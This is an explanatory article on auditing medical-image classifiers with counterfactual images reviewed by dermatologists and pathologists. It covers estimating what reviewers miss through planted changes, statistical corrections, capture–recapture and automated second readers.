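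This choice affected what the dermatologists could find. At a weight of 30, the same classifiers would probably have yielded fainter changes and shorter lists. Even at 3, training does little to make a generator produce an obvious tint if the classifier already responds strongly to a faint one. The features a classifier is most sensitive to may therefore be among the hardest to see in its counterfactual images.

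A weaker penalty also leaves more room for unrelated changes, and DeGrave and colleagues found a source of these in the original method. The network that rated realism also received the score band each copy was meant to match, so it gave higher ratings to copies that looked typical of that band. To test whether this could mislead an auditor, the team put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma picture used to train a generator. The classifier had been trained on pictures without dots, so it was unlikely to rely on them. The generator altered the dot anyway, and an auditor could have concluded that the classifier used it. When the team trained a generator with a network that rated only whether a picture looked real, the generator did not change the dot. The test is convincing because the right answer was known, but it covered only one conspicuous object.

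### What the dermatologists reported

The dermatologists recorded darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, and it was their most common entry for every classifier. They usually saw it in the malignant copy, which is consistent with medical practice. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it was not trained on, where the darker pigment tended to appear in the benign copy. The dermatologists therefore recorded what the images showed even when it contradicted medical knowledge.

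They also reported many other signs that doctors use, such as more colours, irregular networks of pigment and a blue-white veil over the lesion. Hair was a more doubtful clue, since it usually went with benign copies in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant copies in clinical ones. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the two reviewers, told Stanford HAI, an AI institute, that a classifier had made an "incorrect association between melanoma likelihood and hairiness", and that finding such faults would let developers correct them.

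Other attributes related more to photography than to skin. On dermoscopic images, a pinker background was among the ten most frequent attributes for all five classifiers. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists recorded it in 42% of pairs, more often than anything except darker pigment. They noted blurriness for SSCD, and darker images and cooler colours for SIIM-ISIC on clinical photographs. They occasionally mentioned reflections.

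These reports are good evidence that experts see more than clinical features, but they don't show that experts see everything else equally well. Dermatologists look for reddened skin as part of their work, so they may be better prepared to notice a pink tint than a green one. The complete list for dermoscopic images contained 29 attributes of the lesion, 14 of the background and only two others, blurriness and artefacts. This imbalance could reflect what the classifiers use, what the generators can draw or what dermatologists have words for.

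Nor is 42% a hit rate, because nobody knows how many of the pairs really differed in tint.

### Testing a reported colour change

A program can change a picture's colour without changing anything else, so DeGrave and colleagues could test directly whether pinkness mattered. They shifted the colours of each of the 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection by a fixed amount in different directions around a colour circle. They chose an amount that was visible but plausible. Then they compared each classifier's scores before and after the shift.

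DeepDerm gave pinker pictures lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the dermatologists' reports had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be enough to move many borderline cases across a threshold. The test also supports the team's view that the pink background is an effect of lighting or colour balance, since cameras use similar calculations to correct for the colour of the light.

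The results also show that it is risky to use the number of reports to measure an attribute's influence on a classifier. The dermatologists reported pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm. DeGrave and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of magnitudes directly. How often reviewers report an attribute depends on how sensitive the classifier is to it, how many pictures it applies to, which changes the generator tends to make, and how well reviewers can notice the change.

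The colour test could also detect colour effects that the reviewers had not named, because its shifts covered a full circle of hues. If the classifier responded strongly to a hue missing from the dermatologists' notes, the image pairs would be worth checking again, since either the reviewers missed that tint or the generator never produced it.

Most of the reported attributes are much harder to test. No available tool could reliably add an irregular pigment network to a mole without altering something else. Even brightness was difficult to test. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral dissertation with a revised account of the audit, reports that repeating the colour shift with three methods gave consistent results, but changing brightness in three ways led to different conclusions.

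Darker background skin was the second most frequent entry for clinical images. In some pairs the darkening covered all the visible skin, which could mean that the classifier responds to skin tone, poor lighting or the camera's exposure. The dermatologists saw and named the change, but they couldn't tell which of these differences it represented. The distinction matters because a classifier that rates darker skin as more malignant would treat some patients unfairly.

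### Agreement between the two dermatologists

The preprint reports how well each dermatologist agreed with the classifiers about which copy looked more malignant. To show whether the two dermatologists agreed with each other about what had changed, DeGrave presents their conclusions side by side. The dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute played a role and in which direction, but often differed on how frequently it appeared.

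DeGrave concludes that the frequencies are good enough for rough comparisons but that small differences between them are probably meaningless. One reason is that a reviewer may, by chance, notice a change in one pair and overlook it in the next. Training also affects what reviewers notice. A dermoscopy specialist, for example, may concentrate on the patterns that dermoscopy courses teach.

When both reviewers independently report the same direction of change for an attribute, such as more pink in the copies that DeepDerm calls benign, the difference is probably real. But their agreement is little evidence that the list of attributes is complete, because two people with similar training can overlook the same attribute without their records showing any disagreement.

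The results also vary with the vocabulary, and DeGrave acknowledges that other experts might have grouped the free-text entries into broader or narrower categories. Suppose reviewers record a yellow tint in 12% of pairs and an orange tint in 10%. Listed separately, both may look minor, but a single category called "warmer colours" would cover up to 22% of pairs and rank much higher.

### A checklist for pathologists

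Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, stained to make cells visible. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, which generates counterfactual images of these slices. MoPaDi edits an image much as Cohen and colleagues' method edits chest X-rays, by shifting a list of numbers that summarises the image, but it uses a diffusion model to draw the result.

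A slide is too large for a classifier to process whole, so the team cut each one into small square tiles. For some tasks, the team had only the patient's overall diagnosis, so the classifier had to learn which tiles mattered. There, the team altered the tiles that had contributed most to the classifier's answer.

Three pathologists, joined by a trainee for one task, then reviewed rows of four or five images. Each row had the original on the left, the altered copy on the right and intermediate steps between them. The reviewers used a prepared checklist to tick every feature they saw in the original and in the altered copy.

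| Classifier's task | Rows | Raters | Main changes in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability, a genetic marker in bowel cancer | 52 | 3 pathologists | Towards high instability: loss of glands, more solid growth, more mucus |
| Normal bowel lining or tumour | 30 | 3 pathologists and a trainee | Towards tumour: abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth appear, mucus-producing cells disappear |
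| Two types of lung cancer | 32 | 3 pathologists | From squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma: glands appear, signs of keratin recede |

The 52 rows for the first task came from 26 patients, with two tiles per patient. This sample is much smaller than the dermatology audit's, but three or four people looked at every row.

Experts mark the features present in each image on the checklist, and the researchers work out the changes afterwards, so the checklist also records what stayed the same. In the lung task, some tiles that were meant to be turned into adenocarcinoma still showed squamous features, which a list of differences would have left out. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that this may be because the classifier gives more weight to other features.

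The checklist records whether a feature is present, but not how much of it there is. If a tumour has some mucus in the original image and much more in the copy, a pathologist will tick mucus for both, and the results won't show the increase. This makes the checklist poorly suited to tints, which usually vary by degree. The dermatologists, by contrast, could report that an attribute was stronger in one copy.

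The pathologists also probably had no place in the survey to record a tint. Žigutytė and colleagues describe the checklist as a set of tissue features relevant to each task, and the survey results they discuss are all of this kind. They noticed diffuse colour changes themselves but mention them separately. In the microsatellite instability task, many altered images showed visible colour changes typical of slides from particular medical centres, and a program measured significant changes in the average intensity of the cell nuclei.

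On the checklist for normal and tumour tissue, the item closest to a change in staining was unusually dark nuclei, a sign of cancer. If a generator made the stain darker throughout, a pathologist might tick this item, and the survey would then report a change in laboratory staining as a change in the tumour.

### Counting a feature when one rater ticks it

The published bars show the percentage of images in which at least one rater ticked a feature. This rule makes sense for a search, because one sharp-eyed pathologist is enough to get a feature recorded. But it also lets one rater's mistake through. If n raters each tick a feature with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

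P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each rater ticks the feature | At least one of three raters | At least one of four raters | At least two of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 27% | 34% | 3% |
| 30% | 66% | 76% | 22% |
| 60% | 94% | 97% | 65% |

If a feature is absent from every image but each of three raters wrongly ticks it 10% of the time, it will seem present in 27% of images. The task with the trainee had four raters, which raises the figure to 34%, so its bars are not quite comparable with the others. A real feature that each of three pathologists sees only 60% of the time will be reported in 94% of the images that contain it.

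The rule can also make a change look smaller in relative terms. Suppose each rater ticks glands in 60% of originals and 30% of copies. Each rater's rate halves, but the bars fall only from 94% to 66%. Real raters tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

Next to the bars, Žigutytė and colleagues show how well the raters agreed on each feature, using an average of Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters:

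κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two pathologists each tick a feature in 10 of 100 images, with five images in common. They agree on 90 images, five with the feature and 85 without. By chance, they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. When a feature is rare, a raw agreement of 90% can correspond to a modest kappa.

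The bars are easier to interpret alongside kappa, because when a bar is tall and its kappa is low, much of the height may come from one rater who reported the feature more readily than the others. But each kappa combines originals and altered copies. Pathologists might agree well about glands in real tissue and poorly about generated ones, and the combined figure would hide the difference. An audit also needs raters to agree about what changed, and kappa only measures their agreement about what is present.

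For breast cancer, two raters described the changes without a checklist. The results are easier to interpret because the team reports how many changes both raters noted. In eight examples where an invasive lobular carcinoma turned into an invasive ductal one, both raters noted darker nuclei in five and abnormal cells in four. Agreement between two raters is stronger evidence than a tick from one, but eight examples are too few for precise percentages.

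### Separating stain from tissue structure

The colour changes led Žigutytė and colleagues to ask how much of the classifier's response came from the stain. For each original and its altered copy, they made two hybrids. One had the original tissue structure with the copy's stain, and the other had the copy's structure with the original stain. They ran the classifier on all four images and divided the total change in its score into two parts. The part due to stain is:

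φ_stain = ½ · [s(new stain only) − s(original)] + ½ · [s(copy) − s(new structure only)]

Here s is the classifier's score for the target answer before the classifier converts it into a probability. The formula averages the effects of changing the stain first and changing it last. The part due to structure has the same form, and the two parts add up to the total.

For example, suppose the original scores −4 and the copy scores 5, a total rise of 9 points. The hybrid with only the new stain scores −3, and the hybrid with only the new structure scores 3.6. Changing the stain first adds 1 point and changing it last adds 1.4, so its share is the average, 1.2 points. Structure accounts for the other 7.8.

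When Žigutytė and colleagues altered images of tissue from 108 patients to look more like cancer with high microsatellite instability, the classifier's median score rose by 8.9 points. Changes in tissue structure contributed a median of 7.4 points, and changes in stain contributed 1.1. When they altered the images in the opposite direction, the score fell by 7.6 points, with 6.6 from structure and 0.7 from stain. Structure had the larger effect in every patient, and they conclude that the classifier relies mainly on it.

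This is good news about the classifier, but the stain's contribution is not negligible. If we treat the score as log-odds, 1.1 points would triple the odds, raising a probability of 25% to 50%. For a quarter of the patients, stain contributed more than 2.4 points. An audit based only on the pathologists' ticks would probably have missed this influence entirely.

The division is approximate, as the team acknowledges, because the program that transfers the stain can't separate it perfectly from the tissue. If some of the copy's colour remains in the hybrid that has the old stain, the calculation will count part of the stain's effect as an effect of structure.

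This method, like the colour shift in the dermatology audit, can measure the effect of a diffuse change without relying on anyone's eyesight. But in both audits someone first had to suspect that colour mattered. Dermatologists suspected it in one, and researchers who looked at the generated images themselves suspected it in the other.

### Free text, checklists and team review

The two audits suggest different uses for free text and checklists. Free text let the dermatologists report blurriness and cool colours without anyone listing these first, but it requires reviewers to think of a description for every change. A checklist prompts reviewers to look for each item and makes their answers easier to compare, but they can only report features that are on it.

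The pathologists' findings on microsatellite instability agree with earlier research, which Žigutytė and colleagues count in the classifier's favour. This agreement is weaker evidence if the checklist consists of features known from that research, because the pathologists could then hardly report anything else. The team's computer measurements are stronger evidence. A program that counted cells found more immune cells in tissue altered to show high instability, as expected of such tumours, and three separately trained classifiers also responded to the altered tissue in the intended direction.

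The dermatologists switched from free text to a menu after 100 pairs, so comparing their records from before and after the switch could show whether the menu changed what they noticed. The pairs came in random order, so the first 100 should be much like the rest. If reports of pinkness jumped once "pink" became a menu item, the dermatologists had probably been overlooking it or not bothering to describe it. Practice could have a similar effect, so in a cleaner test, one dermatologist would start with the menu and the other with free text, and then they would swap.

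Lang and Cole-Lewis describe a third arrangement at Google, where an interdisciplinary group interprets the output of StylEx, a system that isolates the attributes influencing a classifier and shows them separately. A mixed group may recognise changes that mean nothing to a clinician. The preprint presents the group's interpretations as hypotheses about which visual signals are correlated with the task. This is sensible because a correlated signal may accompany the disease without causing it, and experts can describe the signal correctly without knowing why it is there.

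### Spotting a synthetic image

Several teams have tested whether experts can tell generated images from real ones. These tests don't measure whether experts notice changes between images, which is a different skill. An ophthalmologist comparing two versions of the same retina can notice that only one has a haemorrhage, even if the haemorrhage looks completely real.

Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal photographs, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds. Participants picked out the diffusion model's images 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Images from an older method, which covered lesions with artificial-looking blood vessels, were much easier to spot. The ophthalmologists identified 90.4% of them and the AI researchers 80.6%, which suggests that medical knowledge helps people recognise implausible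 anatomy.

The set never included the copy's original. The three photographs showed either all healthy eyes or all diseased eyes, and the original belonged to the opposite group. Participants therefore could not compare two versions of the same eye, so the 36.3% does not measure how many changes they would have found if they could.

A second test comes a little closer to an auditor's task. Five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 altered photographs showed diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral. They were right about 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the altered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The edits had added or removed visible signs of disease well enough to support a diagnosis. But an ophthalmologist could reach the right answer by noticing a single haemorrhage and overlook every other change. The team had also selected altered photographs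 that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

In the pathology study, four raters judged 150 real and 150 generated images one at a time and mistook 41.7% of the generated ones for real. This realism helps an audit by keeping obvious flaws from distracting reviewers, but it can also remove a clue. A reviewer may notice a badly drawn blood vessel because it looks wrong, but can find a well-drawn change only by comparing the image with its counterpart.

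### What a missing attribute can mean

The colour shift confirmed that the dermatologists were right about pinkness, but no similar check exists for attributes they left out. Lesion size, for example, was on the dermatologists' list but not among the most frequent entries for any classifier. The records would look the same under any of three explanations. The classifiers may rely little on size. The generators may seldom change it, as DeGrave suspects, because similar generators struggle with large changes of shape. Or the lesions may have changed size in many pairs, but by amounts too small for the reviewers to notice.

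Rare objects pose a similar problem. A classifier might respond strongly to surgical stitches, but experts will rarely mention them in their reports if hardly any of the photographs contain them. DeGrave also suggests that classifiers may use patterns for which people have no concept. For instance, programs can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult. Researchers have identified some of the differences between male and female retinas, but these explain only part of the programs' success.

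When the right answer is unknown, comparing the same attribute across classifiers is safer than ranking the attributes of one classifier. A ranking could mislead because reviewers may catch nearly every change in pigment but only a third of the changes in tint. Comparing across classifiers is more reliable only if reviewers find the attribute about equally easy to see in each set of images. They may not if one classifier's generator produces fainter tints than another's, or if darker pigment draws attention away from the tints more often in one set.

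## Estimating what an audit has missed

Organisers can correct a misleading ranking of attributes if they measure how often the reviewers notice each one.

### From reports to true frequencies

Suppose an attribute truly changes in a share e of the image pairs. Reviewers report it in a share h of those pairs (their hit rate) and in a share a of the other pairs (their false-alarm rate). Over the whole audit, the share of pairs in which they report it is:

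f = e·h + (1 − e)·a

The first term counts the real changes that reviewers caught, and the second counts the changes they imagined. The figures in the table are invented.

| Attribute | True frequency (e) | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (a) | Reported frequency (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour tint | 40% | 15% | 2% | 7.2% |
| Lesion feature | 10% | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |

The tint changes four times as often as the lesion feature, yet reviewers report it less often. An audit that ranks attributes by number of reports would wrongly place the lesion feature above the tint.

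Organisers who know h and a can solve the equation for e:

e = (f − a) / (h − a)

This gives 0.052/0.13, or 40%, for the tint and 0.088/0.88, or 10%, for the lesion feature. The result describes how often the generator changes an attribute, not how strongly the audited model responds to it.

The correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and medical researchers use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) study its use with language models that grade other models' answers. They also derive the uncertainty of the corrected figure. Suppose an audit has n ordinary pairs, m₁ test pairs in which the attribute is known to change and m₀ test pairs in which it is known to stay the same. The variance is then approximately:

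variance of e ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + e²·h(1 − h)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·a(1 − a)/m₀] / (h − a)²

With 500 ordinary pairs and 200 test pairs of each kind, the 95% range is about 6% to 14% for the lesion feature and 15% to 65% for the tint. The tint's range is wide mainly because the correction divides by h − a, which is only 0.13, and this magnifies any error almost eightfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. The difference is smallest for the attributes reviewers find hardest to see, which are also the ones that most need correcting. In this example, the rough estimate is still enough to rank the tint first again.

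### When more pairs help

A reviewer with a hit rate of 15% will still probably discover the tint if the audit is large. In any one pair, the chance that the tint changes and the reviewer reports it is 0.4 × 0.15, or 6%. Over 100 independent pairs, the chance of at least one correct report is 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.998. But the reviewer will greatly underestimate how often the tint changes, correctly reporting it in 6 of the 100 pairs on average when it changes in 40.

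This calculation assumes that misses are random. Suppose instead that 15% of reviewers notice every tint and the other 85% never notice any. The average hit rate is the same, but a single reviewer has a 15% chance of reporting the tint, however many pairs the audit contains. With two reviewers, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 28%, and with ten it rises to 80%. If the tint is too faint for anyone to see, h is zero, and neither more pairs nor more reviewers will help.

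The correction formula also fails when nobody reports an attribute. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automatic quality check on a conversational food-ordering program. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no reports and no false alarms, the formula gives an estimate of zero for any hit rate above zero, so it can't recover the true frequency.

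Failure to notice defects was only part of the cause. A language model scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and its written comments often mentioned defects that fitted none of these categories. In a larger set of conversations, 114 comments described faults in the shopping cart or in order confirmation, and the model scored 113 of them under brand voice. In any case, the quality check did not use the scores. In an audit of images, an attribute might similarly go unreported because the menu has no suitable item. Organisers should therefore test whether reviewers can see and record an attribute before treating a lack of reports as evidence that it is absent.

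### Planting known changes

Organisers can measure hit rates by planting known changes among the ordinary pairs. To plant a tint, they could take a pair from the audit, cancel any existing difference in average colour, and tint one image by a chosen amount. The pair's other differences would remain and could still draw the reviewer's attention. To measure the false-alarm rate, they would cancel the colour difference in other test pairs and add nothing. Reviewers would not know which pairs were tests, and the test pairs would not count towards f.

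The planted tints need to be about as strong as the real ones. If reviewers find 90% of strong tints but only 15% of faint ones, a test with strong tints will make an audit of faint ones look much more complete than it is. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the same correction to ratings of language models and recommends it only when the test cases are representative and numerous enough.

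Small tests can be misleading even when the result is perfect. A reviewer with a true hit rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of finding 20 out of 20 planted changes, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. After a perfect score on m planted changes, the lower limit for the true hit rate is:

lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/m)

For 100 out of 100, the limit rises to 97%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a quality check's true hit rate could be as high as 13% even if it catches none of 23 defects.

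In the invented example, with only 20 planted tints instead of 200, the 95% range for the tint's true frequency would run from zero to about 90%. But at 90 seconds per pair, a test with 400 pairs would take each reviewer ten hours, compared with about 24 hours for the whole dermatology audit. Planting several attributes saves some of this time, because a pair with a planted blur and no tint can also serve as an unchanged pair for the tint. Organisers should avoid making planted tints much more common than real ones, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are frequent.

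Organisers need to plant changes only for attributes that software cannot measure. Software can measure the average colour, brightness and sharpness of every image in the audit, so organisers can see which pairs differ and by how much. They can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates for these attributes from the reviewers' existing notes. DeGrave and colleagues' records would suit this analysis.

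### Evidence from airport screening

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted items seen by 728 screeners over four years. They first asked how many items it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. About 100 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for rough comparisons, as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90%. As hit rates rose, the differences between screeners shrank,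 and by the last six months the same reliability took 189 items.

Reliability for other numbers of items followed a standard formula closely:

new reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is the length of the new test relative to the original. If a 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7, a 20-item version has a reliability of only about 0.32. Twenty planted changes per auditor would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between auditors.

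Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on planted items with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had almost 1.5 times the odds of catching a real one. Screeners overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Scores on planted items can therefore identify the better screeners while overstating how often screeners catch real items.

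Overstating the detection rate in this way would make an audit's corrected frequencies too low. Suppose 40% of pairs contain a real tint, and reviewers detect 30% of planted tints but only 15% of real ones. If they report a tint in 7.2% of pairs, the formula would give an estimate of 19%, less than half the true frequency.

Planted items may be easier to find partly because some look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted items. After a correction for how the images were selected, 34% showed visible artefacts or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose objects in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. In an audit, a tint added by a simple program might be more even than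 the generator's own tints, and reviewers could learn to recognise it. Organisers could check for this by asking reviewers afterwards to pick out the planted pairs.

The airport's records do not give a false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject many bags for real violations such as oversized liquids. Audit organisers can avoid this problem because they prepare both images in each test pair. They should also wait until the test ends to tell reviewers how they did. Immediate feedback may motivate screeners, but in an audit it could teach reviewers to look for the planted attributes and so change the hit rate during the test.

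### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Organisers can also estimate the number of missed attributes from the overlap between two reviewers' lists. This method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to an estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896, and notes that it applies to any search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

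Suppose reviewer A lists 12 attributes, reviewer B lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. B found 8 of A's 12 attributes, or two thirds. If B also found two thirds of all the attributes there are, B's ten attributes imply a total of 15:

total = (A's attributes × B's attributes) / attributes on both lists = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 14 different attributes, so the reviewers have probably missed one.

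*Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* compares a database search of a medical journal with a hand search. It estimates that there were 160 articles in total and that the two searches missed two of them (95% range: zero to six). Software engineers have considered using the same technique to decide whether to inspect a document again, but *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* points out that earlier studies of such inspections had not compared the predicted number of remaining defects with the actual number.

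The calculation assumes that one reviewer's chance of finding an attribute does not depend on whether the other found it. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) uses related methods to estimate how many killings are missing from lists of victims. It explains that the estimate will be too low if an incident on one list is also more likely to appear on the other. This is likely to happen with two dermatologists because they share much of their training. If the generator also changed five attributes that neither could see, the true total in the example would be 20, but their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 15.

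Even reviewers who work independently can produce an estimate that is too low, because some changes are easier to see than others. Suppose a tint changes in 100 pairs, strongly in 40 and faintly in 60, and each reviewer catches 75% of the strong tints and 5% of the faint ones. Each will report about 33 tints, and about 23 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of slightly less than 50, about half the true number, because the reviewers find mostly strong tints.

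False alarms raise the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example had added two imaginary attributes, and none had matched, the estimate would rise from 15 to 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. A high estimate is therefore a reason to check the lists for errors as well as to look for more attributes, but a low one provides little reassurance that few were missed.

### Automated second readers

A vision–language model, which can answer questions about images, could serve as an additional reviewer, but tests suggest that organisers would need to measure its hit rates too. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on pairs of images with four possible answers: the real difference, two false ones and "no difference". In 147 of the pairs, the team had shifted the colour of an entire face photograph by at most 12 units out of 255 in any channel. The best model identified 93.9% of these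 shifts and the worst 1.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The weakest models often chose "no difference".

A model can detect one type of change well and miss nearly all of another. Grok 4.3 identified 87.1% of the colour shifts, but only 15.3% of the texture changes and 5.3% of changes in noise. A test with planted tints would therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can detect smoother skin. Wan and colleagues included no unchanged pairs, so their results do not include false-alarm rates.

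Models do much worse when they have to list differences themselves than when they choose from options. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed a single visual property of a web page, such as letter spacing, and asked 13 models to describe what was different. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named 40.7% of the changes, though it had correctly answered 89.6% of the multiple-choice questions in *VDiff-Bench*. The two tests used different images, so the format may explain only part of the gap, but the gap is still a reason to measure auditors' hit rates with open lists as well.

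The web-page test also included 500 unchanged pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a difference in 1.6% of them, while another model did so in 24.2%. Two models raised no false alarms but named only about 5% of the real changes. Types of change that changed the pixels more were not easier for the models to name.

Both tests predate today's strongest models, so their hit rates probably underestimate that of a new audit. Neither used counterfactual images of a medical classifier.

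A model may also describe what is typical instead of what is in the picture. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested eight models on pictures altered to contradict common knowledge, for instance by giving an animal an unusual number of wings. GPT-5 answered 46.7% of the questions correctly when given only the altered picture, and 54.5% when also given the original. Seven of the eight models improved with both pictures. Cropped or enlarged views of the relevant area helped the two commercial models, but hardly helped the six open ones and often made them perform worse.

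The questions deliberately reminded the models of what is normal, which made the test harder than an ordinary comparison. But a model that associates melanoma with dark pigment could make similar mistakes in an audit, so organisers should not tell it which copy the classifier rated malignant.

Simpler programs can mark the regions that changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a program that checks whether an image editor has removed the right object. It converts the original and edited pictures to greyscale, subtracts one from the other and filters out isolated pixels. The researchers discarded a pair if more than a fifth of the picture had changed, or if less than half of the changed area matched the intended object. They later inspected 141 of the remaining examples by hand and found the edit and its description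 correct in 124.

This method suits local changes better than tints. Greyscale conversion usually combines the colour channels like this:

grey value = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Adding 10 units of red and removing 5 units of green makes a picture pinker but changes the grey value by less than 0.1 units, so the program would miss the tint. For an audit, the program should compare each colour channel separately.

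Organisers could then collect the pairs in which the software measured a visible difference but the reviewers reported none. Reviewers could look at these pairs again, perhaps with the two copies alternating in the same place. This would help separate changes they had overlooked from changes they had seen but considered unimportant.

### Testing an attribute directly

Organisers can test whether the audited model responds to a reported attribute by changing only that attribute and running the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with colour and Denton and colleagues with facial attributes.

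The average change in score can be near zero even when individual scores change, because increases for some faces may cancel decreases for others. Denton and colleagues therefore also count how often the classifier's answer changes in each direction. They found larger effects among faces with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so a test should include enough of these borderline cases.

This method does not require reviewers to notice the attribute, but the edit must change only that attribute. When the team added heavy makeup to a face, the hair often changed too, and sometimes a beard appeared or disappeared, so any of these changes could have affected the score. The team proposed asking people whether they noticed differences other than the intended one, but left a large study for later. If those people overlooked the change in the hair, the organisers would wrongly attribute its effect to the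 makeup.

As a control, *Counterfactual Tests* also ran pictures through the editor with an instruction to preserve everything. Removing an object shifted the models' answers more than this control did, so the editor's general side effects could not explain the whole shift. Organisers could use the same control before concluding that a tint affects a classifier.

### Legal requirements

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, and override or stop it. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers notice a fault.

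Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that helps doctors detect disease describes studies that compare how accurately doctors interpret medical images with and without the software. These studies concern the diagnosis of patients, and no FDA guidance appears to require a hit rate for people who review counterfactual images.

Baggage screening has stricter rules. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate on planted items must train further and pass a test before they return to work.

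### What an audit report should state

Without such rules, readers of an audit depend on what its organisers choose to publish. The table lists what readers would need to know to judge how much the reviewers may have missed. Its entries are invented and describe a pink tint.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Image pairs | 500 reviewed, after 140 others were discarded for visible flaws |
| Size of the change | Median colour difference of 3 ΔE units in the pairs with a measured tint |
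| Reviewers | A dermatologist and a photographer, with 250 pairs each |
| Display and time | Side by side, then alternating; 90 seconds per pair |
| Instructions and vocabulary | "List every difference", in free text, with a reminder to check the background |
| Reports | 36 of 500 pairs (7.2%): 31 with the tint in the malignant copy, 5 in the benign copy |
| Hit rate | 30 of 200 planted tints of 3 ΔE units (15%; 95% range 11% to 21%) |
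| False-alarm rate | 4 of 200 test pairs without a tint (2%; 95% range 1% to 5%) |
| Corrected frequency | 40% (95% range 15% to 65%) |
| Overlap between reviewers | 12 and 10 attributes, with 8 in common; estimated total 15, probably too low |
| Direct test | The tint alone raised the classifier's score by an average of 0.06 |
| Attributes without a measured hit rate | Skin texture, hair and the shape of the lesion |
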